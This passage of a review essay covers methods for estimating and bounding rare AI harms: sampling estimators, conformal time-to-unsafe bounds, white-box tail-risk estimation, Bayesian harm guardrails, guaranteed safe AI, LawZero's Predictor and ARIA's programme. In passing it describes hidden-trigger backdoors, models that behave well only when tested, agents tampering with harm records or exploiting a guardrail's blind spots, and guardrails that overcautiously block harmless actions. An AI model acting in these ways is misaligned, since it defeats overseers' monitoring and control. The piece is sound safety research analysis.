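The formula is correct on average if the unsafe model can produce every answer that the original can, but the estimate from a particular sample can still be far off. Suppose the original also gives a second kind of harmful answer with a probability of $10^{-3}$, but the unsafe model gives that kind only once in 100,000 answers. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe model has a 0.5% chance of including one. In the other 99.5% of cases, the estimate stays near $10^{-4}$, although the true total is 11 times higher. To reduce this risk, Angell and colleagues mix the unsafe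 model's predictions with the original's, or switch back to the original model partway through an answer.

The smallest estimates also have not been checked against ordinary sampling. If 10,000 answers include no harmful ones, the true probability could still be as high as $3 \times 10^{-4}$, so such a sample can't confirm an estimate of one in 8 million. The result also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly labels one harmless answer in a thousand as harmful, ordinary sampling will give an estimated risk of 0.1% even for a model that never gives a harmful answer.

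To test a safeguard this way, a developer could set $h$ to 1 only when an answer is harmful and the monitor lets it through. The method would then estimate how often the model and monitor fail together, without assuming that their failures are independent. However, it requires access to the model's weights, and the estimate applies only to the requests in the test.

### How long until the first unsafe answer?

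Developers may also want to know how many answers a model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) calculate a lower limit on that number. If each answer independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, there is a 90% chance that the first 105,000 or so are all safe.

The developer usually has to stop sampling before an unsafe answer appears. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while most patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues adapt a conformal method for such data. It works as follows:

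1. The developer trains a model to predict from a prompt how many safe answers will come before the first unsafe one.
2. For each prompt in a separate calibration set, the developer decides in advance how many answers to sample at most.
3. To check a candidate limit, the method uses the prompts with enough samples to test it, and gives them weights so that they represent the whole set.
4. It raises the limits as far as it can while keeping the estimated share of prompts that fail too early within α.

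The aim is to guarantee with high confidence that the limit holds for a share 1 − α of new prompts. The prompts must be independent draws from one distribution, but answers to the same prompt may depend on one another. The guarantee can therefore cover an attacker who changes the wording after each refusal, as long as the calibration runs include the same process.

The formal guarantee subtracts a further allowance from 1 − α. With 5,000 calibration prompts and δ = 5%, this allowance is at least 6.5 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes at least 210,000 prompts. The experiments tested Llama 3.2 for toxic answers with a target such as 90%, so one prompt in ten could produce an unsafe answer before its limit. The method can describe failures that are rare among the answers to a typical prompt, but if the danger comes from one prompt in a million, the developer again needs millions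 of prompts.

### Estimating risk from a model's internals

All these methods involve running a model and examining its answers to learn about the tail. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research, describes a different approach in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. It involves searching inside the model for structure that could cause a catastrophe even if no test input triggers it.

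In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, testers would have to invent news articles from 2032 that convince the model. It may be easier to describe a broad distribution of articles, with random names and events, that includes a convincing one. The developer would then use the model's internals to estimate how likely the trigger is under that distribution, and train the model to reduce this probability.

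Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, the probability is $0.01^{20} = 10^{-40}$, too small to measure by sampling. But if a single cause activates all 20 once in a million inputs, the true probability is at least $10^{-6}$. The estimate is useful only if the method finds such common causes.

One version of the method starts with the distribution of inputs and approximates the distribution of activations at each layer, for example by a normal distribution with the right means and covariances. The approximation at the last layer then gives an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. This estimate can be wrong even for a tiny network. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the second computes it again and checks that the two results agree. They always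 agree, but a method that doesn't keep the information about how the first result was computed treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. The Alignment Research Center calls this layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed, partly for this reason, and hopes to model the whole network at once.

The approach also needs a detector that recognises catastrophic actions, which the centre does not know how to build. A better estimate doesn't solve distribution shift either. If the model acts catastrophically only on inputs that the chosen distribution doesn't include, the estimated probability can be close to zero.

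### Does looking inside work better than sampling?

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested the idea on transformers with one to four layers. The rare event was a particular word, such as "tree", being the model's most likely next word. True probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 ordinary runs. The best method based on the model's internals split the activations from each run into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turns $n$ real examples into $n^2$ artificial ones, but assumes that the two parts are independent. The method was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling, which searched for inputs that made the chosen word more likely.

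How the methods rank depends on how researchers score them. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $p$, Wu and Hilton used the loss

$$\frac{q}{p} - \ln\frac{q}{p} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, one ten times too high costs 1.4, and an estimate of zero costs infinity. To avoid infinite losses, they first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer would not have those probabilities. They propose the loss

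$$\int_q^p \frac{t-q}{(t+\epsilon)^{s}}\,dt,$$

with a weight that makes errors comparable across different values of $q$. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when $p = 0$, and $s$ sets the relative cost of estimates that are too low. At $s = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low costs about as much as one ten times too high. At $s = 2$, the loss is close to the one Wu and Hilton used.

Parulekar and Liu scored the earlier methods and a new one of their own without the adjustment. Their method reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For example, eight steps with a probability of 10% each give an overall probability of $10^{-8}$. At each step, it keeps the activations closest to producing the chosen word and creates variations of them. When high and low estimates were penalized about equally, their method had the lowest loss on two of three models and tied on the third.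 When low estimates were penalized much more, the method that recombines activations did better, because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest events and returned zero.

For a catastrophic failure, an estimate of zero is the most dangerous error, so a developer might prefer a method that overestimates. But overestimating in this test doesn't guarantee that the method will overestimate elsewhere. The researchers could identify its bias only because they knew the true probabilities, which Wu and Hilton had measured by running the small models on about 4 billion random inputs of each kind. Parulekar and Liu's new method also badly underestimated some events, because it assumes a distribution of activations that doesn't fit all inputs.

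The clearest success so far is on untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple layered networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method estimates the expected output by tracking the means and covariances of the activations and higher-order measures of their departure from a normal distribution. For networks of width $n$ and fixed depth, they prove that the time needed to reach a small error $\epsilon$ grows as $n/\epsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\epsilon^2$ for sampling. With four hidden layers of width 256, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling.

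Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimating the probabilities of rare events with about as much computation as $N$ samples would take. The error was sometimes below 30% even for probabilities of only $1/(100N)$, where $N$ ordinary samples would usually contain no such event.

These results depend on the random weights, which keep the activations close to a normal distribution. Training can create departures from that distribution that the method doesn't track, and a hidden trigger could be one of them. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* reports that the method breaks down as depth grows, even for random networks. The centre also published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks. It says that matching the accuracy of ordinary sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters,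 would be a major breakthrough. The guard models that developers deploy as monitors can have billions of parameters.

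## Can harm be bounded for each action?

An operator who knows how often a safeguard fails still doesn't know how dangerous an agent's next action is. Conformal prediction can't give a useful guarantee for each action, because it assumes too little about how harm depends on the circumstances. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that assumes more. The guardrail would compute an upper bound on the probability of harm from each proposed action, and block the action if the bound is too high.

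### Theories and their posteriors

Here, a theory is a complete account of how observations arise and how likely each action is to cause harm. Suppose a robot is about to drive fast towards a doorway. One theory is that the floor is dry and the wheels slip on 1% of steps, and another is that the floor is wet and they slip on 20%. The designer gives each theory a prior, its probability before any data arrive, say 99% for the dry floor and 1% for the wet one. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the observations under that theory, then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posteriors. If the wheels slip on both of the first two steps, the posterior of the wet-floor theory rises from 1% to 80%.

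The simplest guardrail would average the theories' predictions of harm, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose driving fast is certain to cause a crash on a wet floor and harmless on a dry one. Before the robot has moved, the average puts the probability of a crash at 1%, even if the floor is wet. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If that member is in the minority, the average can understate the danger. They therefore look for the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the data.

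### Deriving the bound

Let $\pi_i$ be the prior of theory $i$, $w_i$ its posterior after the observations so far, and $p_i$ the probability of harm it predicts for the proposed action. An asterisk marks the true theory. The observations may depend on one another and on the agent's earlier actions.

Data from the true theory are unlikely to make that theory look very implausible. When a new observation $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies $w_*$ by $P_*(z)/\bar P(z)$, where $P_*(z)$ is the probability of $z$ under the true theory and $\bar P(z)$ is the posterior-weighted average over all theories. The reciprocal $1/w_*$ therefore changes by the inverse factor, which has an expected value of

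$$\sum_z P_*(z)\,\frac{\bar P(z)}{P_*(z)} \le 1,$$

because $P_*(z)$ cancels and the probabilities $\bar P(z)$ add up to at most 1. So $1/w_*$ doesn't grow on average. It starts at $1/\pi_*$, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches $1/(\delta\pi_*)$ is at most δ. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, $w_* \ge \delta\pi_*$ at every step, and

$$p_* = \frac{w_*\,p_*}{w_*} \le \frac{w_*\,p_*}{\delta\,\pi_*} \le \max_i \frac{w_i\,p_i}{\delta\,\pi_*}.$$

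The last step holds because the true theory is one of those in the maximum.

Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The divisor is then 0.0005, so the guardrail multiplies every product $w_i p_i$ by 2,000. A theory with a posterior of one in a million that predicts certain harm contributes

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 1}{0.05 \times 0.01} = 0.002.$$

If no theory contributes more, the true probability of harm is at most 0.2%.

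The factor of 2,000 also applies to the theories that fit the data best. If a theory with a posterior of 99% predicts a one-in-10,000 chance of harm, it contributes about 20%. The guardrail can show that an action has at most a 1% chance of causing harm only if every product $w_i p_i$ is at most five in a million. The paper acknowledges that the bound can be far above 100%, and therefore useless.

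A second version avoids this inflation. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least κ times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\kappa < \delta\pi_*$, the true theory stays in this set at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts. In the example, setting κ just under 0.0005 limits the set to at most about 2,000 theories. The one-in-a-million theory drops out if the others hold nearly all the probability, and the leading theory contributes only the one-in-10,000 probability of harm it predicts. But a theory with a posterior of 0.1% that predicts certain harm stays in the set and raises the bound to 100%.

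Both versions hold for all steps and all possible actions at once. The guarantee therefore still holds if an agent chooses its actions after seeing the data, or if a guardrail changes later observations by blocking some actions. For independent observations from a fixed distribution, the paper also proves that once there are enough data, the theory with the largest product $w_i p_i$ predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. The guardrail can then use that prediction without dividing it by anything, but the theorem doesn't give a way to tell when there are enough data.

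### Exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulated game small enough for exact calculations. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, each described by ten random bits. A hidden string of ten bits determines the average reward of every action, so there are 1,024 possible theories, each with the same prior. If the reward on any step exceeds a limit, the game explodes and the episode ends. The agent prefers actions with high expected rewards, which are also the dangerous ones. The researchers wanted to imitate cases where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

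The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each setting. A guardrail blocked every action whose estimated risk of explosion exceeded a chosen limit. If it blocked all ten actions, the episode ended.

| Risk estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| True theory, which a real guardrail would not know | Almost no explosions at strict limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| Average over theories | No explosions at strict limits, frequent explosions and generally less reward than with the true theory at looser ones |
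| Bound for independent data | Few explosions, little reward |
| Set of plausible theories, κ near 0 | Almost every action blocked, so few explosions and little reward |
| Set of plausible theories, κ near 1 | Few actions blocked, frequent explosions |

Even with the true theory, a 10% risk limit didn't prevent explosions, because it applies to each action separately. An agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of causing an explosion.

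At intermediate values of κ, the guardrail performed about as well as the simple average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. The theorem probably guaranteed nothing at these values, because with 1,024 equally likely theories it only gives a guarantee when κ is below about 0.001, and 95% confidence requires κ below 0.00005. At large values of κ, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

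The experiment did not include the first bound, which divides by $\delta\pi_*$. At δ = 5%, that bound would have multiplied every product by about 20,000.

### What the guardrail has to know

If the true theory is missing from the list, its prior is zero and neither bound applies. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior may then never converge. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. The posterior will swing forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. Often the posterior does converge on the theory that best predicts the observations, but that theory can still be wrong about harm.

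The designer also needs a lower limit on the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true. Like the norm bound $B$ in Gaussian process methods, this limit can't be determined from the data. With infinitely many theories, some priors must be arbitrarily small, so no single positive limit covers them all. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior of about $10^{-30}$, and a realistic account of an office or a city would take far more.

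Evidence can overcome even a factor this large if the pessimistic theories predict the observations badly. But if two theories agree about everything the agent has observed and differ only about an action it has never tried, the ratio of their posteriors stays the same however much data arrives. Unless the pessimistic theory started with a much smaller prior than the true one, the guardrail must keep blocking the action, even if it is harmless. The same happens with harm that is too rare to appear in the data. The paper lists this overcaution as an open problem and suggests that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

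Harm also needs a definition, although the bound applies to any event that either happens or doesn't. One difficulty is that the system learns from records of harm, which an agent might tamper with. As long as the records are accurate, the data can't distinguish a theory that predicts actual harm from one that predicts recorded harm, and if κ is small enough, the set of plausible theories will probably contain both. The guardrail can then block the first tampering attempt if the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful. Once an attempt has succeeded, the false records are evidence for the theory that predicts recorded harm.

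Finally, the guardrail has to compute the posteriors accurately and find the most pessimistic plausible theory each time the agent proposes an action. Outside small games, a neural network would have to approximate both. If the network underestimates a dangerous theory's posterior by a factor of ten, it underestimates that theory's contribution to the first bound by the same factor. An agent might learn to propose the actions for which the approximation fails. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that more computation brings such estimates closer to the exact posteriors, so this kind of safety could improve as computers do. More computation would not, however, add a missing theory to the list.

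### Guaranteed safe AI

The proposal belongs to a wider programme that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out. Bengio is a co-author of both papers. A guaranteed safe system, in their definition, comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
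- A verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification, assuming the world model is right.

In the Bayesian guardrail, the theories and their posteriors form the world model, the definition of harm is the specification, and the verifier checks whether the bound is below the permitted limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. The paper compares AI safety with bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas fewer than 0.4% per decade fail now that engineers have a better theory of structures. Testing helped develop that theory, so the comparison is a stronger argument for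 adding theory to tests than for replacing them.

### Can a proof cover the physical world?

Critics object that a proof covers only a mathematical model. Engineers can prove that a Mars lander's program contains no errors of a certain kind, but the landing can still fail because a transistor breaks. Many of the dangers that worry safety researchers have no adequate model. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting everything it could do in a human body.

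Martinez Suñé, replying to one critic, points out that the programme doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, because a safety specification may allow some probability of harm. Some of the criticism assumes otherwise, but the position paper's definition supports this reading, since it allows probabilistic bounds and even estimates that converge as computing power grows. However, a bound of 1% depends on the world model as much as a bound of zero does, so this reply doesn't answer the objection about modelling.

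Dalrymple and colleagues respond to that objection by proposing cautious models. A world model over-approximates reality if it allows for everything that could happen, even if it also allows for things that couldn't. A simple example is a model that allows for the worst-case displacement of a slipping robot. Anything an engineer proves safe in such a model is also safe in reality. The difficulty is to include every real possibility without allowing for so much that no action can be proved safe.

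*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the programme, but one critic in the comments called the idea that this is feasible "risible". The post envisages using the approach for AI systems that people can't safely talk to because the systems might exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. This is the hardest case, because a model that allowed for every possible human reaction would probably rule out almost any conversation.

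Critics also see a contradiction in planning to monitor a system that already has a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor can reveal when the model is wrong. Robust control needs monitoring for the same reason. If the robot slips further than its supposed worst case, the engineer learns that the margin is no longer valid, but the robot may already have hit something by then.

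### LawZero's predictor

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit with Bengio as co-president and scientific director, is developing a guardrail along these lines. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes its central component, the Predictor, a model that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. The training would never reward it for the effects of its answers, which should leave it no incentive to manipulate people.

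Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail compares the probability of harm if the answer is released with the probability if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by at least a set threshold. Doubling a small probability adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, whether the risk rises from one in a million to two in a million or from 0.1% to 0.2%, so the threshold limits the relative increase in risk. Unlike the 2024 bounds, this rule uses the Predictor's estimate of the average over theories, and the designer has to allow for errors by choosing a lower threshold.

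Small increases can still add up. If each of 1,000 answers adds 0.01 to the log-odds of harm and the effects accumulate, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000. The paper treats an acceptable total as a separate condition, which a developer must check or assume.

Its main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the risk of harm too much despite the guardrail:

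$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

The paper groups randomly initialised Predictors by how well they score on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. The paper argues that both should be small, because to cause a complicated harm, the Predictor would have to underestimate the danger of many answers in a coordinated way, and nothing in its training would reward that.

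In the paper's example, for a mental-health chatbot to harm 100 users, the Predictor has to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors make each error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$. The paper calls this figure illustrative and doesn't assume independence in the theorem. The figure depends heavily on independence. If 0.1% of Predictors share one flaw that causes all the errors, $R$ is at least about 0.1%. Nobody can calculate $C$ or $R$ directly. Tests could show that $R$ is large but can't prove that it is small.

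The guarantee is also relative to the exact posterior, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data and the prior fail to reveal. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse or prompt injection either. The paper sets requirements for converting text into suitable training data but gives no finished algorithm. It leaves empirical tests of its main assumptions to future work.

LawZero's plans are more immediate. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) presents the Predictor as a way to monitor other companies' AI systems and block harmful actions. The first goal is a guardrail that developers can attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. LawZero (2026) announced in late July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale.

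### Safeguarded AI changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to put the ideas behind guaranteed safe AI into practice. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

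ARIA has since stopped an £18 million project to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected. Dalrymple thought that many of the required abilities would soon arrive without the project. ARIA moved the money to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write mathematical models and proofs.

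Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that its planners had hoped the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, but that this hope had proved wrong. A gatekeeper offers little protection against a model that anyone can run without it. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but existing projects, such as a study of pharmaceutical supply chains, were to be completed.

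ARIA now accepts proposals on a rolling basis for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each finished system. Earlier work suggests that such proofs can be valuable. In a US defence research programme, formally verified components, such as an operating system's core, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann notes that the effort of writing proofs has historically risen steeply with system size, and expects AI to reduce it. Even some critics of guaranteed safe AI think the software security work is worth keeping.

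These methods suit software because engineers can describe exactly what a program is supposed to do. A proof could show that a firewall passes only the traffic its rules permit, as long as the hardware works as specified, but it could not show that the permitted traffic is harmless.
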